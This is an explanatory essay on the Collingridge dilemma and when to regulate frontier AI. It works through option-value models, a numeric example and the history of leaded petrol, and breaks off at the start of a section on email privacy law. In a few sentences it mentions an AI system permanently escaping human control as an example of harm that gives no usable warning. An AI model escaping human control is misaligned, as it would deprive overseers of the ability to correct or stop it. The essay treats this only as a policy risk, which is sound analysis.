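# The Collingridge dilemma and when to regulate frontier AI

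## What the Collingridge dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, who set out the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on technology policy usually call the early lack of knowledge the information problem and the later difficulty of making changes the power problem.

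Lawmakers now face the dilemma in artificial intelligence, especially when they regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, producing computer code and answering questions in law or chemistry. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. This year's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, but a statute needs a fixed criterion. Many laws therefore use a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations in training, such as 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion), above which the developer takes on legal duties. The exact definition differs from law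 to law.

### The argument of 1980

Collingridge began from two conditions. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has them or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology so that the effects do not occur. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the difficulty as a formal dilemma, which runs roughly like this:

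1. People can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or by reacting to the consequences as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails because the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails either way.

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in the fuel, the drain on a non-renewable resource or the changes in social life. Decades later these effects were well known, but it was hard to do much about them.

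*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge's book as saying that too little can be known about a technology early on "to warrant controlling its development". The word "warrant" suggests a standard of proof. Somebody may well suspect harm at the start, but suspicion rarely meets the standard that governments demand before they restrain an industry. Read this way, the dilemma is a weaker claim than that nothing can be known early on, and a single example of an early warning does not refute it.

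### Why better forecasting is not the way out

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to solve the information problem, and Collingridge expected them to fail. He based this on the difference between risk and ignorance. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, give each a probability p and a value v, and choose the option with the highest expected value (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …). Under ignorance, the list is incomplete. A planner in 1908 who had never thought of smog would have left it out of the sum rather than giving it a low probability, and calculating more carefully with the other outcomes would not have revealed it.

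Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Collingridge called one such loop the hedging circle and illustrated it with electricity. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast comes true, the large stations seem prudent, and nobody finds out how well a smaller, more dispersed system or spending on efficiency would have worked.

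Even a perfect forecast would not solve the power problem. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, none of which a forecast supplies. Political support is probably the most difficult of these, because it tends to follow visible harm. While legislators wait for that harm, the technology becomes entrenched, as investment, habits, dependence and political backing accumulate until it is hard to change.

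### What Collingridge recommended

Collingridge put most of his effort into answering the dilemma, but people who cite it often describe only the problem, as if he had proved control impossible. Genus and Stirling reviewed how scholars of "responsible innovation" use his book and found that they cite it often but engage much less with the rest of its argument.

Collingridge's answer draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by discovering errors. Some decisions about technology will be wrong, and nobody can say in advance which, so Collingridge favours decisions that are easy to correct. In his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that can be removed quickly and cheaply. Collingridge called this "corrigibility". AI researchers now use that word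 for an AI system's lack of resistance to human correction, so "correctability" is a safer term for the property of decisions.

A town can test a one-way street with paint and traffic cones. Drivers and shopkeepers will point out any mistake within weeks, and a crew can undo it in a morning. If the town digs an underpass instead, it may take years to learn that the underpass is in the wrong place, and that mistake is much harder to undo.

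Three related criteria go with correctability. Controllability is how effectively, cheaply and quickly people outside the industry can steer a technology over its whole course, whereas correctability concerns a particular error. An irrigation authority that rents pumps can move them when farmers change crops, but one that has built a dam is left with a flooded valley. Collingridge defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying the remedy if the decision proves mistaken. When nobody can estimate that cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice then loses less money.

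Flexibility means keeping several options open. A city that heats its homes from several sources, for example, can abandon one and still heat every home. Insensitivity to error means that a wrong choice leaves the result not much worse than the right choice would have, provided the mistake is found and corrected in time. An electricity company that adds small turbines each year loses little if its demand forecast is 10% too high, whereas a company ten years into building a single giant power station loses a lot.

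Collingridge treated ease of correction, ease of control and keeping options open as equivalent, and conceded that all of them usually cost money. His later work also lists signs that a technology will be hard to correct, none of which requires forecasting a particular harm: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. From this he drew a demanding practical rule, which was to avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps.

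### How a technology becomes entrenched

The car illustrates this process. Manufacturers invest in factories and governments invest in roads, and these investments pay off only if people keep driving. Filling stations, repair shops and suburbs without bus services grow up around the car. Collingridge stressed this interdependence because changing one developed technology means changing many others. Users come to depend on the car too. A family that has bought a house thirty miles from work cannot give up the car without giving up the house or the job. By then, carmakers, their employees and motorists have a reason to defend the arrangement and the organisations to do it.

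Genus and Stirling point out two further obstacles in Collingridge's account that most readers miss. The first is competition, which can reduce variety because rivals who believe in the same future all try to perfect one design and stop looking at others. The second is dogmatism among experts. The people who know most about a technology often work for the large organisations that commissioned it, and Collingridge thought this made their advice too optimistic and too narrowly technical.

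Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses an urn to explain why early choices count for so much more than late ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportions always settle, but they can settle anywhere from nearly all red to nearly all black.

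If an outsider adds one black ball at the start, when the urn holds one ball of each colour, the chance of drawing black rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the outsider adds it when the urn holds 500 of each colour, the chance rises from 0.5 to 501/1001, or about 0.5005. This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because a single ball can change the outcome at the start, when nobody can tell where the draws are heading. By the time anybody can see the outcome, a single ball hardly changes it.

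Economists call processes like this "increasing returns", because each step along a path makes the next one more attractive. Pierson takes four conditions that produce increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four apply to the car. They are high set-up costs, learning through use, coordination effects (a choice becomes more beneficial as more people make it), and expectations that come true because people act on them.

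### How a rule locks in

Pierson's main claim is that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than markets are. This counts against reading Collingridge as a simple argument for early legislation, because laws are also subject to rule lock-in, the tendency of a law to persist after its assumptions have proved wrong.

Pierson's four conditions apply easily to AI, though he was not writing about it. A legislature might set a compute threshold and require one particular safety test for every model above it. Developers would then hire compliance staff, build record-keeping systems and learn how to pass the test, so switching to a different test would mean new expense. A second jurisdiction might copy the text, because copying is quicker than drafting and companies prefer a single standard. Any legislature that later departed from the shared wording would create a mismatch, and companies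 would complain about it with some justification. Developers would also plan their next models on the expectation that the rule will stay. The firms that sell the test, the consultants who explain it, and perhaps the largest developers, who can bear the expense more easily than a newcomer, would gain from the rule and oppose its repeal.

An assumption behind the imaginary law then fails, because developers have learned to get better results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds that count only the operations used in training. The law now misses models its drafters wanted to cover, and Pierson gives several reasons to expect that nobody will reopen it to fix this.

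Politicians rarely gain from repairs whose benefits come after they leave office. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of the US pension system, which he called "some other guy's problem". Legislative procedure also favours existing policy, often by design, because those who pass a law want to protect it from opponents who may win the next election. It is also hard to tell whether a law works. Safety laws aimed at rare disasters are an extreme case, because one would expect to see ten years without a disaster whether the law was excellent or pointless.

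The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that avoidable lock-in is rare in markets, because investors back whatever will pay in the long run. Pierson replies, convincingly, that legislatures have nothing like a capital market to make them look further ahead. But Pierson also gives a counter-example in the British government's move to metric units, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once and the state could simply order it. Ordinary statutes are also easier to change than constitutions. Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that the concept has spread to almost any process where someone can claim to find increasing returns. A claim that a particular AI law is locked in therefore needs evidence of what companies have spent on it, who would lose from a change, and what happened when somebody tried to amend it.

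Collingridge developed his criteria for decisions about technology, but they can also rank laws, because a law is also a decision made under ignorance. A threshold that an agency can reset each year is easier to correct than one that only a new statute can change. A law that lapses after five years unless renewed forces legislators to review it. Laws can become locked in too, but a mistaken law is generally easier to undo than an entrenched technology. Legislators must overcome political resistance to undo the law, while changing the technology generally requires them to replace equipment and habits as well.

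### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma." The best systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They do not recommend a particular policy.

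The evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's dilemma but not identical. For Collingridge, the only problem with the early stage is that nobody knows enough. The evidence dilemma adds a second problem, which is that acting early can lock in rules. On the late side, Collingridge worried that people would lose the ability to change course, whereas Bengio and colleagues mostly stress the harm that people may suffer in the meantime. This difference matters for policy because, if that harm is the only drawback of delay, a government can wait, watch and step in when the damage starts to mount, but stepping in later may not work if control itself is slipping away.

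In 1908 nobody knew about smog from traffic, but some of the missing evidence about frontier models already exists inside the companies that develop them. These developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how their models did on internal tests, and they often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. Legislators can address this part of the information problem by requiring disclosure, which does not depend on predicting the future. The rest of the problem is harder to address. Bengio and colleagues report that developers themselves cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that tests before release do not reliably show how it will behave in use.

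### Objections

Croy doubts that the two halves of the dilemma fit together as neatly as the argument requires. For most of their lives, most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor impossible to change, and people get better at predicting their effects gradually. So people can act in the middle period, when they know something and can still change something. This seems right, but the middle period may be short or may not exist at all. That depends on whether people learn about a technology faster than they come to rely on it. If reliance grows faster, the middle is the worst time of all, because people can no longer change the technology and still lack evidence about its effects.

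Late control also sometimes succeeds. In 1959, roughly one flight in 25,000 in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash. In recent years, the odds in the United States and the EU have been about 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, credit safety regulation for the improvement, though better engineering surely contributed too. Airlines were well established long before most of those rules. But aviation does well on Collingridge's own test, because the public learns of a crash within hours, investigators can usually find the cause, and airlines want the fault fixed as much as anyone. Regulators also made flying safer without having to persuade people to fly less. An entrenched technology is harder to control when its harms are slow and diffuse, or when they come from the use that makes it profitable.

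People can foresee some harms. Croy points out that anyone in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, and Collingridge offers no test for when a technology counts as new. The point about warrant partly answers this objection, because one person's foresight is not yet public knowledge and a dominant expert can keep it from becoming so. This happened with lead, where the findings of one leading authority of the 1930s became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Still, the objection narrows the dilemma. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is already solid evidence in AI on fraud with generated media and on software vulnerabilities, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on models, laboratory studies and theory. A legislator can cite the information problem much more plausibly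 about an AI system that escapes human control than about a voice-cloning scam.

Another criticism, which Genus and Stirling trace to Johnston in 1984 and Kiran in 2012, is that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate, as though technology developed by its own logic and society could only intervene early or late. Collingridge answered in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Eguiluz and colleagues likewise locate the dilemma in human decisions and institutions. If they are right, as seems likely, the speed of entrenchment is partly a matter of choice. Governments can slow it without knowing which harm will occur, by declining to subsidise a favoured design, keeping alternatives in use, or refusing to make a public service depend on one supplier.

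Correctability takes money and time, and the most damaging objection, made by Croy, is that nobody can say early on how much of it to pay for. If a planner in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, that planner could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes ahead may also be trivial, and when the goal is urgent, as with a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route can be more reasonable. Genus and Stirling acknowledge a related tension between taking small steps and addressing problems such as climate change, which seem to call for faster and broader action.

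Collingridge's defence was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. One can rank options this way without predicting any misuse. Selling access to a model over the internet is easier to reverse than publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a developer can withdraw access but can never recall the copies. But published weights also benefit researchers and smaller companies, and the ranking doesn't show how much of that benefit is worth giving up to keep the decision reversible. Judging that requires at least a rough estimate of how likely publishing the weights is to be a mistake and how bad the mistake would be, which is the kind of estimate Collingridge hoped to do without.

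## A worked example of deciding now or later

In the 1970s, economists began to put a value on the choice between acting now and acting later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that people who expect to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Economists call the extra value of keeping such a choice open its option value.

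### Where option value comes from

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner can develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the planner learns what each use is worth only when the second period begins.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in period two the developed land will be worth 60, while the forest will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. A planner who compares averages sees 60 for development and 50 for the forest, and builds in period one. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value keeps it if it is worth 100, and otherwise builds and gets 60. Waiting therefore yields 80 on average, so the option value is 20, and building in period one makes sense only if the extra period of development earns more than 20. In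 general, E[max(A, B)], the average value of the better option chosen after learning, is never less than max(E[A], E[B]), the better of the two averages.

Waiting has value here because it brings information and the planner can still act on it, not because the planner is especially averse to risk. If either condition fails, the option value is zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, states explicitly that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. The second condition is more of a problem for AI. A legislature would gain nothing by waiting if it could not pass a law even after the evidence came in.

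### When the rule and the harm are both irreversible

In the forest example the developer takes the irreversible step, so option value favours holding the developer back. If the irreversible step is the law, the same reasoning favours waiting to legislate. Pindyck (1998) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental policy usually involves both kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the rule proves needless. But acid damage to a lake may also be permanent, so Pindyck calls preventing it a "sunk benefit". Standard cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects. The sunk cost favours waiting, while the sunk benefit favours acting early.

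*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses a hypothetical pollutant to show that which effect is larger depends on the numbers. Ending the emissions costs $2 billion, none of which can be recovered. The pollution now does $20 of harm per ton each year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal odds. A standard analysis supports the policy because it yields benefits worth $2.5 billion. But the government can also wait ten years and act only if the harm is high, which is worth $87 million more than acting at once.

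Small changes to the assumptions make acting now the better choice. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. At the original rate, acting now is better by $98 million if the policy is correctable enough that the government could recover 90% of its cost by repealing it after ten years.

Pindyck also widened the range of possible harm to $0 or $40 while keeping the average at $20. With no chance of recovering the cost, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst case was now worse. A government that waits saves money if the harm turns out to be low, and it will still adopt the policy if the harm is high. So greater uncertainty about AI is not by itself a reason to regulate sooner, unless it also raises the average harm people expect. This result assumes that a government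 that waits will be able to act when the ten years are up.

### Models of when to regulate AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) adapts this reasoning to a technology that can spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may be headed for a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming but grows more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

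The planner should let a sector switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the cost of being stuck after a disaster multiplied by μλη, where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, so the multiplier starts at 0.5% a year. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which would fall to about 0.08 after twenty such years.

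The best path is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. In the model's illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The faster technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the output still to come. This result holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. It is also sensitive to the model's 4% discount rate, since adoption falls towards zero as the technology's growth rate approaches 4%.

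In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can change the order by leaving low-damage sectors free to adopt and barring high-damage sectors until the technology has a better record. But the regulator must already know roughly which sectors would have high damage, so part of the information problem remains.

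The weakest assumption, at least for frontier AI, is that a year without disaster is evidence that the technology in general is safe. Ten years without disaster from one generation of models may be little evidence about the safety of a much more capable successor. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely the technology is used, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something or add to the risk.

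*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops that second assumption. In its model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which they cannot reverse, and by letting time pass, which delays the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from the public's. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator resets as information arrives. The company may go slower than the cap, but since it has more to gain and less to lose from scaling up than the public does, it will do so only when it has a good reason. Among policies with the same worst-case result, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

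Another question is how much a pause would improve safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge lowers the hazard, but developers produce it with the same computing power that advances the frontier, and nobody knows how productive the safety research will be. That research may become more productive over time, a possibility the paper takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

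Acemoglu and Lensman's planner and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can act as soon as they learn something, which no legislature can do. Real governments may fail to pass a law they need or to repeal one they don't.

### The example

The following numbers are invented and don't describe any actual law. There are two periods, and future losses count as much as present ones. A danger from AI is real with probability 0.2. If it is real and nobody regulates, it causes losses of 2 in period one and 20 in period two. By the start of period two, everybody knows whether the danger is real.

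Legislators can pass a strict rule in period one. The rule halves the harm and costs 1 in each period it stays in force. If the danger proves imaginary, they have a 0.5 chance of repealing the rule before period two. If the danger proves real, they have a 0.5 chance of making the rule fully effective at the same cost.

Or they can wait. If the danger proves real, a fully effective law, also costing 1, passes at the start of period two with probability q. This is the chance that everything the law needs is in place by then, including the expertise, the legal authority and the votes.

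| | Danger imaginary (0.8) | Danger real (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule, period one | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Early rule, period two | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Waiting, period one | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting, period two | 0 | q × 1 + (1 − q) × 20 = 20 − 19q |

The early rule costs 1.5 in total if the danger is imaginary and 8 if it is real, so its expected cost is:

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8

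Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. Its expected cost is:

0.2 × (2 + 20 − 19q) = 4.4 − 3.8q

Waiting is better when 4.4 − 3.8q is less than 2.8, which means q must exceed 1.6 / 3.8, or about 0.42. So even though the danger is probably imaginary, waiting is better only if legislators have more than about a 42% chance of passing an effective law once they know they need one.

Suppose that legislators are certain to correct the early rule, repealing it if it is needless and strengthening it if it is too weak. Period one still costs 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. Period two costs only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for the strengthened rule when the danger is real. The total falls to 1.4, half of what it was, and the break-even q rises to (4.4 − 1.4) / 3.8, or about 0.79. If nobody can change the rule, it costs 4.2, and waiting is better once q is above about 0.05. The case for early regulation therefore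 depends heavily on whether the law is designed to be corrected.

Guaranteeing correction saves 1.4, of which 0.4 comes from repealing a needless rule (0.8 × 0.5 × 1) and 1.0 from strengthening a weak one (0.2 × 0.5 × 10). A clause that makes a law lapse after a few years helps only with repeal. With these numbers, letting an agency strengthen a weak rule is worth more than making sure a needless one expires, though the balance would shift if the rule were more expensive or the danger less likely.

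#### Adding a transparency law

A transparency law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but sets no safety standard that their models must meet. Suppose that one costs 0.1 in total and prevents no harm by itself. If q is 0.4, waiting without it costs:

4.4 − 3.8 × 0.4 = 4.4 − 1.52 = 2.88

The law might raise q, for example because officials gain experience and legislators see reports of incidents. If it lifts q to 0.6, the expected cost is:

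0.1 + 4.4 − 3.8 × 0.6 = 4.5 − 2.28 = 2.22

But the law might also persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem. If it lowers q to 0.3, the expected cost is:

0.1 + 4.4 − 3.8 × 0.3 = 4.5 − 1.14 = 3.36

So the same law is either better than both waiting and the original early rule, or worse than both. Its cost hardly matters, because a rise in q of less than three percentage points would offset it. The result depends mainly on whether the weak law is a foothold, which makes a stronger law easier to pass, or a ceiling, which makes a stronger law harder to pass. Safety advocates disagree about which to expect.

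Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, in effect propose that governments spend heavily to raise q. They want governments to avoid burdensome rules for now but start hiring experts, gathering information and creating flexible legal powers, because building such institutions takes years. They would put almost no limit on this spending. In the example, raising q from 0.4 to 1 is worth 0.6 × 3.8 = 2.28, which is large compared with the other costs but finite. A near-unlimited budget makes sense only if the possible harm is far greater than 20, or if preparation also brings large benefits. Winter and Bullock do assume stakes on that scale, starting from the possibility that AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. However, hiring experts can raise q only so far if legislators won't give their agency the powers it needs.

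### What the example leaves out

The 0.2 is the least realistic number in the example, because nobody knows the probability that a danger of this kind is real. If it is 0.1, the break-even q drops from 0.42 to about 0.03, and waiting is almost always right. If it is 0.4, the break-even q rises to about 0.62. Two well-informed people could easily differ by that much. Acemoglu and Lensman also used 20%, which they got by doubling the roughly 10% median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. That is reasonable in a model but a weak basis for choosing between statutes.

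Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) face the same difficulty in *Both Eyes Open*, which uses game theory to model competing AI companies and private regulators. In their model, regulation slows companies needlessly when the risk is low and skipping precautions makes a company much faster. They describe both the risk and the gain in speed as highly uncertain, and cite the Collingridge dilemma as the reason. Waiting may help because, as the OECD chapter notes, it can improve estimates of the probabilities, but it helps less with Collingridge's deeper worry, a harm that nobody has thought to include in the table.

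The example also assumes that there will be a second period in which to use what people have learned. Some harms would rule that out, such as a catastrophe that kills most people or an AI system that permanently escapes human control. Suppose the whole harm of 22 arrives in period one. The loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 whatever q is, because the late law comes after the damage. The early rule halves the harm and brings the total loss to 3.8, so it is better even if legislators are certain to respond well afterwards. This reasoning applies only to harms that would arrive without a usable warning, and evidence for those is the hardest to get.

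A cascade falls in between, because there is a second period but acting in it achieves less. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI risks may spread this way when many products depend on one model and when companies connect AI systems to each other and to infrastructure. They compare this to a pandemic. Closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know a lot, closing the border may achieve little, so the case for a strong measure can weaken even as the evidence for it improves.

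In the example, this means the late law is no longer fully effective. If it prevents only half of the period-two harm, waiting costs 4.4 − 1.8q, and q must exceed about 0.89 for waiting to be better than the original early rule. If the late law prevents less than 45% of the harm, waiting is worse than that rule even when the law is certain to pass.

Kolt and colleagues add that the harm from delay often grows exponentially, while the burden of early action grows linearly. If a failure doubles in size every month, a six-month delay makes it 64 times larger, whereas six months of precautions are six times as burdensome as one month. They conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for instance by tightening safety standards when interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, show a dangerous capability.

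The strength of this argument depends on how connected the systems are, and Kolt and colleagues accept that an AI system in a closed setting probably poses less severe risks. They also assume that the burdens of early action merely add up, which is too optimistic for some laws, because rule lock-in can make a bad law harder to repeal each year. The argument from cascades is therefore much stronger for a precaution that a regulator can lift in a week, such as an extra safeguard pending final test results, than for a statute.

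## Three earlier technologies: leaded petrol, stored email and recombinant DNA

The worked example used invented probabilities that legislators would correct an early rule or pass an effective law late. Past technologies show what correction has depended on, though they cannot supply the true probabilities. Governments allowed lead in petrol for fifty years before they began to remove it. The US Congress wrote a privacy rule for email in 1986, when few people used it, and the rule is still in the statute although the reasoning behind it stopped being valid long ago. American biologists restricted gene splicing in 1974, before anybody knew whether it was dangerous, and began to lift the restrictions about four years later.

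### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors' new high-performance engine suffered from "knock", in which the fuel ignites too soon. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead prevented this. General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil set up a firm to make the additive and called it "Ethyl", so that the word "lead" would not alarm buyers. Ethanol also prevented knock, but Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, point out that it was likely to be much less profitable.

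Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors about the risk. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have no detectable lead. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of each other, and dozens more fell ill. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal tests that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the bureau had agreed to send its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation for approval.

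The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a one-day conference in Washington. There the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. He was describing the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book. Henderson also pointed out that the Surgeon General could not forbid the product, or even spend public money investigating it, without a special act of Congress. This lack of power had nothing to do with entrenchment. Federal law would have covered petrol if it had been a food, and Henderson wanted Congress to close the gap.

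A committee of seven experts then studied the fuel for about seven months. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" it, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. They admitted that they had examined few people over a short time, and that years of exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease. They therefore insisted that the investigation continue and asked for public money to pay for it.

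This was close to what Collingridge would later recommend, but the further investigation hardly happened. According to Needleman and Gee, there was virtually no independent research for several decades, and most information came from the industry and the scientists it sponsored. The most influential of these scientists was Robert Kehoe, who had presented animal experiments at the 1925 conference. Nriagu's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* describes the principle Kehoe laid down that year, which separated conjecture about harm from hard facts and left the industry to regulate itself. Critics could hardly produce such facts when almost nobody outside the industry was looking for them. The early warnings were largely forgotten, and Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* observed that most public health experts had come to think the controversy began in the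 1970s.

So ignorance was only part of the failure. In 1925 experts knew that lead was a poison and that it accumulated in the body. They did not know whether small daily doses from street air would harm people who showed no symptoms. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, some of the hardest discoveries for regulators to deal with are those showing that a familiar substance is harmful at levels once thought safe. The finding is uncertain at first, and an established industry already has a reason to dispute it.

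#### How Collingridge used the case

Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge, drawing on this history, called the domination of a research field by a few specialists the "Kehoe problem". He also supervised McEvoy's 1979 doctoral thesis at Aston, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, which shows that experts still disagreed widely after half a century of leaded petrol use.

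Kehoe believed that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. City dwellers in Britain typically had between 10 and 25. Kehoe had found levels of up to 15 in Mexican villagers who lived far from industry, and concluded that such amounts were natural and safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson put the natural level at about 0.2. By that estimate, people in British cities had 50 to 125 times the natural level. McEvoy judged that the evidence could not settle the matter and that waiting for proof might allow irreversible damage to children.

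McEvoy's answer was to treat control as insurance. Nobody could put a value on the benefit of removing lead, but an analyst could estimate what each method cost per microgram of reduction in blood lead. If one method was cheap, a government could adopt it without knowing whether the harm was real. This is a practical way to act under ignorance, but Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too, because McEvoy conceded that the approach cannot show whether even the cheapest control is worth its cost.

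#### Why removal took so long

Octane rating measures how well a fuel resists knock. An engine that compresses its fuel more gets more power from it but needs a higher octane rating, and lead was a cheap way to provide one. The US Department of Energy's *Engine Compression Ratio and Gasoline Octane Rating Diverge* (2018) reports that engine compression and octane ratings rose together from the 1920s to the 1970s. By then, removing lead would have required refiners to invest in other ways of raising octane, or carmakers to design engines with lower compression. Many older engines also needed lead to protect their valves. When Britain was changing over in the late 1980s, about two-thirds of its 22 million cars and light commercial vehicles could take unleaded fuel, according to Esso figures in Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989*. In 1988, 11% of filling stations sold it.

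The United States began cutting lead in petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which were the easiest way for carmakers to meet the exhaust limits set by the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to cut lead. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court sided with the agency by five votes to four. The judges held that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. By then Congress had given a federal agency more authority than Henderson had asked for in 1925.

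Stronger evidence arrived after the phase-out had started. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that schoolchildren with more lead in their teeth did worse on a range of mental and educational measures. The British government's Lawther Report of 1980 was still reassuring, according to Sutton's history of leaded petrol in *Chemistry World*. Britain reversed its position in 1983, when a royal commission recommended removing the lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, 73 years after it first went on sale. It was still in use in 117 countries in 2002, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped using it in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

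Late control eventually worked. Engines and refineries adapted, and lead levels in children's blood fell quickly once levels in the air fell. But most of the damage lead does to a child's brain is permanent, so the phase-out protected later children without helping those the fuel had already harmed.

### Email stored for more than 180 days

In the mid-1980s it was unclear whether American law protected email from the police. The federal wiretap statute dealt with telephone calls and spoken conversations. The Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people lose constitutional protection for records they entrust to a business such as a bank, and emails were stored on a company's computers. Congress responded early by passing the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986.

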